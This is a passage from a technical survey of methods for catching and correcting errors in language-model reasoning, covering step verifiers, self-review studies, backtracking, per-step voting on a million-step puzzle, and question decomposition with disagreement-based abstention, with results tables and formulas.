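3. **Accept or correct it.** If the step is sound, the generator moves on. If not, the verifier names the type of error, explains it and gives an instruction for fixing it. The generator can retry up to three times.

Each step has to be small enough to write as two things and a relation between them, such as "Lake Eden, is located in, Alberta". That makes it easier to find the passage that supports or contradicts the step.

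One example question is whether Lake Eden and Missisa Lake are in the same country. One passage describes Eden, a place in New York, and another describes Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada. The generator placed the lake in New York, and when it checked its own step, it judged the step correct. The verifier's feedback directed it to use the passage about Alberta.

To build the verifier, Kwon and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 11,500 reasoning steps, many with errors that a larger model had inserted. They tested it with five generators of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

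| Method | 2WikiMultihop | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 80.8 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 76.7 |
| Generator checks itself | 78.6 | 83.7 | 63.3 | 75.2 |
| SAFE | 90.8 | 90.3 | 75.6 | 85.6 |

SAFE's gains were largest on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains of reasoning. Its feedback also helped most when it included instructions for the generator's next step. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, accuracy was 77.9% with only an explanation of the error and 85.4% with only an instruction. Verifying questions are similar because they are used to find the right fact, not just to test the wrong one.

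The gains were smaller with stronger models. On 300 questions, SAFE raised accuracy from 85.0% to 88.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 86.7% to 90.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. All of GPT-5.4 mini's improvement came from 2WikiMultihop, while its accuracy stayed the same on HotpotQA and fell by two points on MuSiQue. With 100 questions per set, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

These tests are also easier than those used for Verify-and-Edit, because the generator received ten passages that included all the necessary evidence. Kwon and colleagues also removed questions for which their software could not find a fully supported line of reasoning, including 14% of those in MuSiQue. The remaining questions therefore suit a verifier that looks for this kind of support.

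In a smaller experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage from each question and trained the verifier to notice the gap and write a search query. Three generators averaged 44.9% without a search and 85.8% with three retrieved passages added. Because missing evidence triggers the search, it can run even when the generator is confident.

About 64% of the errors that the verifier flagged were procedural, such as repeating a step or drifting off the subject, which suggests that factual errors are only part of the problem. Verify-and-Edit has no check for procedural errors. SAFE can also fail, because its generator sometimes ignored correct instructions and repeated the mistake.

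### When the check is wrong

Checking every step creates more chances to flag a correct one. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with ReasonDiag, a tool that looks for errors in long reasoning traces. It checks factual claims by searching the web and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from earlier steps. If a trace gives the Hubble Space Telescope's launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, the web search should catch the error, but the logic program should accept the later step "2025 − 1992" because it follows from the false date.

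Chen and colleagues tested the tool against human labels on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. It found about 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong, partly because they designed it to miss as little as possible. It counts a claim as an error if the sources conflict or the search finds no sources, and its logic check rejects even small leaps in reasoning. A plain prompt asking GPT-5 to judge each sentence was more precise, at 43%, but found only 66% of the errors.

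A program that rewrote every sentence ReasonDiag flags would therefore change about two correct sentences for every wrong one. Chen and colleagues instead have the tool mark suspicious steps and show the evidence for and against each one, so that the reader can judge.

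## Correcting errors without outside facts: self-checks, backtracking and voting

Retrieval helps when a reasoning step contains a factual error, but it does little for arithmetic mistakes or invalid inferences. Most of the errors that SAFE's verifier flagged were procedural. To correct errors like these, a model can review its finished answer, go back to the first wrong step and continue from there, or generate each step several times and take a vote.

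### How errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. A chain of s steps is then right with probability pˢ. If p = 0.99, the chain is right 82% of the time for 20 steps and 37% for 100. Raising p to 0.999 increases the 100-step figure to 90%, so small improvements in p matter a great deal over long chains.

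The formula is too pessimistic for the long traces of reasoning models, where many steps don't contribute to the final answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 1,260 traces from five models and used other language models to mark whether each step is correct and which earlier steps it builds on. In the reasoning models' traces, only 14.4% of the wrong steps fed into a wrong final answer. Another 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning, and the remaining 6% fed into a correct answer.

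As a rough illustration, if only 14.4% of errors were fatal, a model with a 1% error rate per step would solve a 100-step problem about 87% of the time instead of 37%. The formula fits better when each step uses the previous step's result, as in last-letter concatenation.

### Asking a model to review its answer

The simplest remedy is to have the model look at its answer again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this in three steps:

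1. The model answers the question.
2. The model reviews its answer and writes feedback on it.
3. The model answers the question again with the feedback in the prompt.

They repeated steps 2 and 3 at most once, so two rounds of review took five calls. In one setting, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. In the other, the program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right. This second setting followed earlier studies that had reported large gains. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The models answered the HotpotQA questions from memory.

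| Model | Test | First answer | Two reviews, unaided | Reviews with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 36.5 | |
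| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 36.5 | |

Accuracy fell in every row when the program did not use the answer key. When it did, accuracy could not fall, because the program never let the model change a right answer. The gains with the key are also less impressive because guessing would raise accuracy too. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong first answer, a program that guessed among the remaining options without repeating any would find the right one within two tries half the time. Starting from GPT-4's first answers, this program would reach 91%, more than GPT-4 reached by revising.

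GPT-3.5 corrected some of its own mistakes when it reviewed its answers. In one problem, Christina is buying gift bags for a birthday party at $2 each. She has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest because a quarter of them will not come. The model subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave 9 bags and $18. On review, it identified the double counting and corrected the answer to $24. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four cost $5. The model correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days, but on review it reported a nonexistent mistake and changed the answer.

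When asked to review its answers, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of those it gave to GSM8K problems, and when it did change one, it was more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so a prompt that hints at a mistake can push the model towards one of them. Accuracy fell with all three wordings of the review prompt that Huang and colleagues tried with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, including one that stated that the answer might be correct or incorrect.

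They also looked at two other apparent successes of self-correction. One was multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds produced nine responses per question and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote, scored 88.2% with the same number of responses.

The other case was a writing task in which the model had to use 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly state that the text had to include all of them, and only the feedback step pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues stated that requirement clearly in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction reduced coverage to 75.1%.

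### Repairs and damage

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, repeated the basic test on 29 open-weight models, using questions on reading comprehension (BoolQ), grade-school math (GSM8K), and whether one thing causes another (Corr2Cause). Each model revised its answers once, without help. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

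Whether it helps depends on three numbers. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and H the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)R − aH

A model that is more accurate before revision has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model from Microsoft, first solved 1,220 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. Revision fixed 27 of its 99 errors (a recovery rate of 27%) and broke 31 of its right answers (a harm rate of only 2.5%), leaving it with four fewer right answers.

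At the other extreme, Llama 3.1 8B solved 17.4% of the GSM8K problems before revision and 43.0% after, even though revision made 19% of its right answers wrong. The starting score is suspiciously low, since other models of about this size solve more than 80% of these problems. Part of the gain may therefore come from repairing unfinished or badly formatted answers, and Zhang also warns that the test procedure may have this effect.

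Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide, from the first answer alone, whether to revise it. Always revising cut Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder 30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the saved records do not confirm in every case that the test questions were separate from the training questions.

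### Errors a model can fix but does not notice

A review can fail because the model does not notice the error or because it notices but cannot fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured noticing and fixing separately on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, using older models. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 27% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% of its wrong solutions but fixed 29% when the prompt asked it to check and correct its work. Solving a problem again can evidently correct an error that the model misses when asked only for a verdict.

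Li then had the models name the step where they went wrong and gave them that location as a hint. The share of errors that GPT-3.5 fixed fell from 27% to 15%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 29% to 13%. A hint that points to the wrong step may keep the model focused on the faulty part of its reasoning. Li concludes that the hints hurt all three models, but the third, DeepSeek-Chat, fixed 8 of its 30 errors with a hint and 5 without. That difference is too small to be good evidence that hints help or hurt.

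Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook errors because those errors are in their own text. The experiment placed the same mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and let the model continue. The measure, which Tsui calls the blind spot, compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two cases:

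blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model corrects 80% of the user's errors and 40% of its own, its blind spot is 50%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. The models therefore left many errors in their own text that they could have corrected in a user's.

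Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. Tsui attributes the effect to the fine-tuning data. The typical example in the ordinary datasets contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two datasets made from the output of reasoning models contains between 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction cut the blind spot by 76%.

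These results apply to planted errors, which may be easier to spot than a model's own. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. Every answer in the main tests contained an error, so the tests do not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, which was the most common problem in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

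Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted subtler errors. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and a second model changed a detail such as a decimal place, an operator or a key phrase. The first model then continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it. In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the second model changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated an overtime rate of $15 an hour, then noted that the problem specifies 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

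The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved normally and after a planted error in its own opening.

| Model | Normal | After a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 96.4 | 89.3 |

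The small models almost never recovered, while R1 nearly always did. QwQ, the other reasoning model, did much worse when the altered opening came from a different model, solving 24.0% of the problems. Silver and colleagues found that it often failed to start its usual self-checking when continuing text in an unfamiliar style.

### Checking inside reasoning models

R1 probably recovers so well because, like other reasoning models, it checks its work as it goes. In the traces that Lee and colleagues analysed, reasoning models checked a recent step an average of 19.1 times per trace and a complete answer 6.1 times. When a check of a recent step led to an explicit correction, 64% of the original steps had already been right, compared with 84% of the new ones. The new steps were also about four times as likely to contribute to a correct final answer.

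When models check their own reasoning, most of the checks don't change the result. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in traces from four models working on competition mathematics. Around a third of the steps in the reasoning models' traces were reflections on earlier reasoning. For Qwen3 8B, about half of these reflections rechecked an earlier result, and the rest mostly reconsidered the approach. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. Reflections made up the largest share of steps on the MATH problems, which are easier than the AIME problems in the same test.

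If the figures from the two studies can be combined, 19 checks per trace would produce one to three corrections. Those corrections may decide the answer, so removing every check would be risky. Long and colleagues instead try to predict which checks are unnecessary. They collect past checks by the same model and label whether each one found an error. When the model starts a new check, the program looks up similar past checks. If those rarely found an error, it inserts a short instruction to move on. Skipping the checks predicted to be unnecessary cut the number of tokens by up to 20.3% while accuracy stayed about the same.

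### Thought-ICS: go back to the first wrong step

In a review like the one Huang and colleagues tested, the model usually rewrites its whole answer, including the parts that were right. Thought-ICS (Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts) keeps the steps before the first error and rewrites only the rest. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues developed it at Meta with university researchers and described it in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026).

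```
thought_ics(question):
    steps = write one step at a time until there is an answer

    repeat up to 10 times:
        if check(steps) accepts the answer:
            return steps
        n = model(question + numbered steps)   # first wrong step
        if n is "none":
            return steps
        steps = the steps before n
        steps = steps + new steps until there is an answer

    return steps
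```

The prompt specifies one observation, calculation or deduction per paragraph. Each call stops at the end of a paragraph and the next call continues the text, so the program does not have to split a finished text into steps. To find the error, the model reads the numbered steps and names the first one that the problem and the earlier steps do not justify. The prompt for this check includes an instruction not to solve the problem again.

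Samanta and colleagues first tested Thought-ICS with a check that used the answer key. The model learned that its answer was wrong, but not where the error was. In one example, Qwen 2.5 32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines in space. Its first two steps correctly found the direction of the lines and a vector from a point on one line to a point on the other. In step 3, the model proposed measuring that vector along some direction perpendicular to the lines. In three dimensions there are many such directions, and most give the wrong distance.

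| Attempt | What the model did | Answer | Step it blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picked one perpendicular direction in step 4 | About 3.7 | Step 4 |
| 2 | Kept step 3 and picked another direction | About 6.4 | Step 3 |
| 3 | Kept only steps 1 and 2 and used the formula for the distance from a point to a line | 7 (correct) | |

The second attempt failed because the text still contained the flawed plan. To measure how much this matters, Samanta and colleagues had three Claude models mark the first wrong step in each solution and used the majority answer as a reference. When the kept steps were error-free by this reference, the next attempt was right 2.7 times as often as when they still contained an error. Some of that difference may reflect problem difficulty, because errors in easy problems are easier both to find and to fix.

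The main test ran eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on 540 problems covering competition mathematics, word problems, common sense and graduate-level science. When the answer key was used as the check, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across all eight models.

| Method | Accuracy |
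|---|---|
| First answer | 51.4 |
| Majority vote over 10 answers, no answer key | 59.2 |
| Backtracking in ordinary text, with answer key | 66.7 |
| Thought-ICS, with answer key | 71.9 |

In the third row, the steps were not numbered, so the model had to quote the sentence where it went wrong. In 27% of these attempts, the program could not locate the error, for example because the quotation did not match the text. With numbered steps, that share fell below 1%, which probably explains much of the five-point advantage.

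The comparison with the majority vote is less informative because backtracking, unlike the vote, had up to ten further attempts and stopped at the first right answer. A fairer comparison would also let the model write fresh answers until one matched the key.

### Backtracking without the answer key

In practice, the model has to judge for itself whether its answer is wrong. Samanta and colleagues found that Thought-ICS, relying on the model's own judgement, corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers but made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. About half of the first answers were right, so accuracy rose by only about 3 points. The checks also got worse at recognising right answers in later rounds, so a right answer that fails the first check faces a growing risk of being replaced with a wrong one.

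These two rates give a break-even point. Putting them into Zhang's formula and setting the change to zero gives

(1 − a) × 10.8% = a × 3.9%, so a = 10.8 / (10.8 + 3.9) ≈ 73%

At these rates, checking lowers accuracy once a model gets more than about 73% of its first answers right. At 90%, accuracy would fall by about 2.4 points. These figures are only illustrative, because the rates are averages over eight very different models and would change with the model and the task. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which changed few right answers to wrong ones, had a threshold of about 91% on GSM8K, but its initial accuracy of 92.5% was still too high for revision to help.

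An improved version of Thought-ICS borrows its check from Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes questions that test its draft answer and then answers them in fresh calls that do not show the draft. It also passes the model's reasons for rejecting an answer on to the later stages. The average gain rose to 6.1 points, but it was very uneven:

| Model | Gain in points |
|---|---|
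| Llama 3B | −0.4 |
| Llama 8B | +1.5 |
| Llama 70B | +3.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.0 |
| Qwen 14B | +1.9 |
| Qwen 32B | +3.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +15.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +22.2 |

The two GPT-OSS models, open reasoning models from OpenAI, account for most of the average. They were also the best at judging their own answers. The 120B model flagged 85% of its wrong first answers and accepted 96% of its right ones, while Llama 70B flagged only 43% of its wrong ones.

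Some of their lead may also come from letting the models reason at length, which they could do only during the checks. Samanta and colleagues turned off the GPT-OSS models' hidden reasoning for the first answers to make all the steps visible. Those answers were only about 500 tokens long, while the 120B model's checks used about 10,000 tokens per problem.

Backtracking itself contributed little for these models. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its answer and then rewrites all of it, came within 2.4 points of Thought-ICS on GPT-OSS 120B, a gap that could be due to chance. Self-Refine shows the model its full solution during the check, so a model that judges its own work well does not seem to need fresh calls that hide its solution, or to keep its early steps. Thought-ICS had a clearer lead on Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, 3.7 points on each.

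### Voting on every step

With voting, the model does not have to judge its own work. Self-consistency votes on final answers, so it works only if enough complete chains reach the right answer. It fails on very long tasks because, at 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of a million correct steps in a row is effectively zero, and sampling more chains would not help.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the vote after every step instead. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that wrote the whole solution did well with up to five or six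 disks but failed almost completely with more.

Each call in the new system handled a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next call. Unlike in least-to-most prompting, the prompt did not include all the earlier answers.

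For each move, the program sampled answers until one led every other by k votes. It also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because preliminary tests had linked both to confused reasoning. Easy steps finished after k votes, and the program made extra calls only where the answers disagreed.

### How reliable a vote is

We can calculate how often the vote is right by assuming that each sample gives the right answer with probability p and the same wrong answer with probability 1 − p. This is pessimistic, because wrong answers that differ from each other are easier to outvote.

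If k = 3 and the votes come in as right, wrong, right, right, right, the right answer wins 4 to 1. This sequence has probability p⁴(1 − p). If every vote were reversed, the wrong answer would win 4 to 1, with probability (1 − p)⁴p. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second.

The same ratio holds for every sequence that ends the vote, because the winner always has exactly three votes more than the loser. For any k, the right answer is therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win as the wrong one. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

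P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a task of s steps, the chance of no error is this number to the power s. The table applies the formula to the 1,048,575 moves.

| Accuracy of one sample | k = 1 (no vote) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

Raising the required lead k by one vote multiplies the error rate of a step by about (1 − p)/p. Meyerson and colleagues show that the necessary k therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The formula works only if p is above one half. Below that, the wrong answer is likely to win, and a larger k makes the result worse.

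The steps also have to be small. If one call had to produce 100 moves at 99% accuracy each, only 37% of the samples would be entirely correct, and the program would need far more samples before enough of them matched. The expected amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of moves before choosing one. Reasoning models were not clearly better at single moves than small ordinary ones, so the team picked GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model without reasoning training. A lead of three votes was enough for an estimated 95% chance of success. The run needed more than three million calls and completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

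As with self-consistency, the main threat is that the samples repeat the same mistake, because the formula assumes independent errors. On most moves the errors looked independent. In two separate runs over 10,000 random moves, the model never failed on the same move twice. In the full run, however, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers changed the average error rate little, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

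In last-letter concatenation, for example, least-to-most prompting had an error rate of about 2.5% per word on twelve-word lists. At that rate, the formula predicts that requiring a lead of three votes would get more than 99.9% of the lists right. But if the model usually drops the same letter when it joins two strings, the wrong answer will win the vote.

The result is evidence only about carrying out a given plan. Meyerson and colleagues split the task into single moves, and the strategy in their prompt determined the right move at each point. The model did not have to work out how to split the task or how to solve it. The SCAN experiment has the same limit, since its prompt contained the rules of the language. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and chose the puzzle partly because it separates following instructions from finding a strategy.

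Many tasks also lack answers that a program can compare. A program can check whether two sampled Hanoi moves match, but two sound steps in a proof or an essay may be worded differently. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, though this would add another possible source of error. In a preliminary experiment, they also had models propose ways to split a task and vote on the proposals. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, a task whose parts are easy to define.

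## What decomposition adds as models become stronger

Least-to-most prompting helps when a model can solve the parts of a question but not the whole. Stronger models increasingly find and combine the parts on their own. In tests from 2025 and 2026, giving these models the sub-questions often made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues, who introduced self-ask, named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022. It is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers every part correctly.

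gap = 1 − (parts and whole all right) / (parts all right)

If a model correctly answers all the parts of 50 questions but gets only 30 of the whole questions right, its gap is 40%. Press and colleagues found that the gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models got larger. Bigger models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but their ability to combine two facts improved more slowly.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models on four two-step tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. Each prompt contained ten examples that showed only the input and the final answer.

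| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 (reasoning) | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini (reasoning) | 49% | 18% |

The gap now shrinks as models grow, but it was no smaller in the 405-billion-parameter Llama than in the 70-billion one. The two reasoning models had smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation, and the difference was larger for o4-mini than for R1. Both could reason for up to 2,000 tokens, so they could work out the author before giving the year. OpenAI has not published how o4-mini differs from GPT-4o, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference between their gaps.

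Part of the gap could also come from unreliable knowledge, since a model may get a sub-question right once by luck. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing et al., 2026) therefore counted only questions whose facts a model gave correctly under several wordings. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters recalled the facts with similar reliability, yet they failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that combine two dates, with each figure based on about 20 questions. The best of the three had learned to reason through rewards for correct answers, and the worst by imitating written reasoning. Letting models write out their reasoning cut such failures by a factor of three to five.

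Combining facts is still hard for models when they can't write out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon), and the models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

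### Nine models with a correct list

Models that can write their own steps may benefit little from steps supplied to them. A bad list of steps could also make decomposition look useless, so Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked every list by hand in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*. They used 1,433 questions from six multi-hop test sets and gave the models no outside facts.

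One question is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Its sub-questions are which countries were founding members, what their capitals are, and which of those capitals is furthest north. The later sub-questions contain placeholders for the earlier answers. Madhwal and colleagues compared three formats:

- **Direct.** The model receives only the question.
- **Full list.** The model receives all the sub-questions and answers them in a single call.
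- **One at a time.** The program fills in the earlier answers and sends each sub-question in a new call, without the original question. A last call answers the original question from the results.

The decomposition is fixed in the last two formats. The table shows each model's accuracy with direct answers and how many percentage points it changes with sub-questions, averaged over the six test sets.

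| Model | Direct | Full list | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.8 | +10.1 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.9 | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9 | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.3 | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1 | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2 | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9 | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

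These averages combine very different results across test sets. On Bamboogle, a set of 123 two-step questions, the full list of sub-questions raised Llama 70B's accuracy by 26.8 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 8.1 points, or ten questions. On HotpotQA, no model gained more than 5 points. GPT-5.1's largest loss was 7.8 points on MuSiQue, when it answered the sub-questions one at a time. With the full list, its results changed by at most about 3 points in either direction, which could easily be chance.

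The gain from the full list was about 10 points at 7 billion parameters and 11 points at 70 billion, although Madhwal and colleagues describe a benefit that fades as models grow. It disappeared only in the three commercial models, which had an advantage besides size. The direct prompt asked for a one-line answer with no visible reasoning, which left the open models little room to work through the steps. GPT-5.1 ran with its hidden reasoning set to medium effort, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers.

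An ordinary chain of thought may therefore have given Llama 70B the same benefit as the sub-questions. The full-list prompt also contained solved examples, which the direct prompt lacked. Comparing the results with each model's own chain of thought would show how much of the gain came from the sub-questions.

### Why the gains disappear

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have learned to split questions internally. This is plausible because a model with hidden reasoning can work out the founding members and their capitals before it writes its answer. A list of sub-questions then adds nothing, and it may force the model to take a less convenient route.

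A model can also split a question without writing out the steps, though it does not always do so. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the internal state of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into words after each layer. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they could not detect the director's name, even when the year was right.

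Even when a model's earlier layers retrieve the linking fact correctly, its later layers often fail to use it, according to the review of earlier work in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026).

A model may also get a direct answer right by using a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name next to "United States" so often that it gives this correct answer without working out the year.

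Shortcuts would explain why sub-questions sometimes make a right answer wrong. Madhwal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born. The direct answer, 5 August 1948, was correct. With sub-questions, the model named Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore and gave Parkinson's birth date. If it had identified Elmore when answering directly, it would probably have named him when asked who the artist was.

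That is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model can recall a fact in one run and miss it in the next. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a cleaner test that ruled out shortcuts by training models on invented facts. Without written steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they sometimes combined an invented fact with a real one, so they have a real but limited ability to combine facts.

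Neither explanation covers the most common kind of disagreement, in which the direct answer and the full-list answer were both wrong. This happened in about two thirds of the disagreements for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked for the area of the most populous city in Punjab, GPT-5.1 answered 159 square kilometres directly and 1,772 with sub-questions, while the reference answer was 310. It had identified the city as Lahore but did not know the area, and splitting the question could not supply it. In the remaining disagreements, sub-questions made right answers wrong about as often as they corrected wrong ones.

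### Abstaining when the answers disagree

A disagreement is still useful as a warning. Madhwal and colleagues propose disagreement-based abstention, which works in three steps:

1. The model answers the question directly.
2. The model answers it again with sub-questions, either from the full list or one at a time.
3. Another model compares the two answers. If they differ in meaning, the program returns "I don't know". Otherwise it returns the direct answer.

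They compared this with two simpler methods. In one, the program asks the model whether it is sure of its answer. In the other, the prompt allows the model to answer "I don't know" and includes 15 solved examples, four of which give that answer.

The table shows F1 scores for GPT-5.1. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of abstentions where the direct answer was wrong with the share of wrong direct answers that the method caught. The last row, calculated from GPT-5.1's error rates, shows what a program would score if it never answered.

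| Method | Bamboogle | CRAG | FRAMES | HotpotQA | Mintaka | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| "I don't know" allowed | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Disagreement, full list | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Disagreement, one at a time | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Always abstaining | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

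Disagreement was clearly the best signal on Bamboogle and HotpotQA. On MuSiQue it beat both simpler methods by a wide margin, but GPT-5.1 gets almost half of those questions wrong, so always abstaining would have scored nearly as well. F1 is even less informative for weak models. Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 0.93 on Bamboogle using disagreement, about the same as always abstaining.

CRAG was the exception, because GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways. Verify-and-Edit's agreement threshold also misses errors that the model repeats. Asking "Are you sure?" caught some of these errors, and abstaining when either check flagged the answer increased F1 on CRAG to 0.75.

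Self-consistency is a closer competitor. With a simple majority vote over seven answers, it caught few errors, and GPT-5.1 scored only 0.09 on MuSiQue. Madhwal and colleagues also tried a stricter rule on three test sets, abstaining unless at least six of the seven answers agreed. Disagreement-based abstention still did better with three open models, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only frontier model in this comparison, it scored 0.61 and self-consistency scored 0.67. They chose the strict threshold using the same test questions, which favours self-consistency. Even so, asking Gemini the same question repeatedly worked about as well as splitting it.

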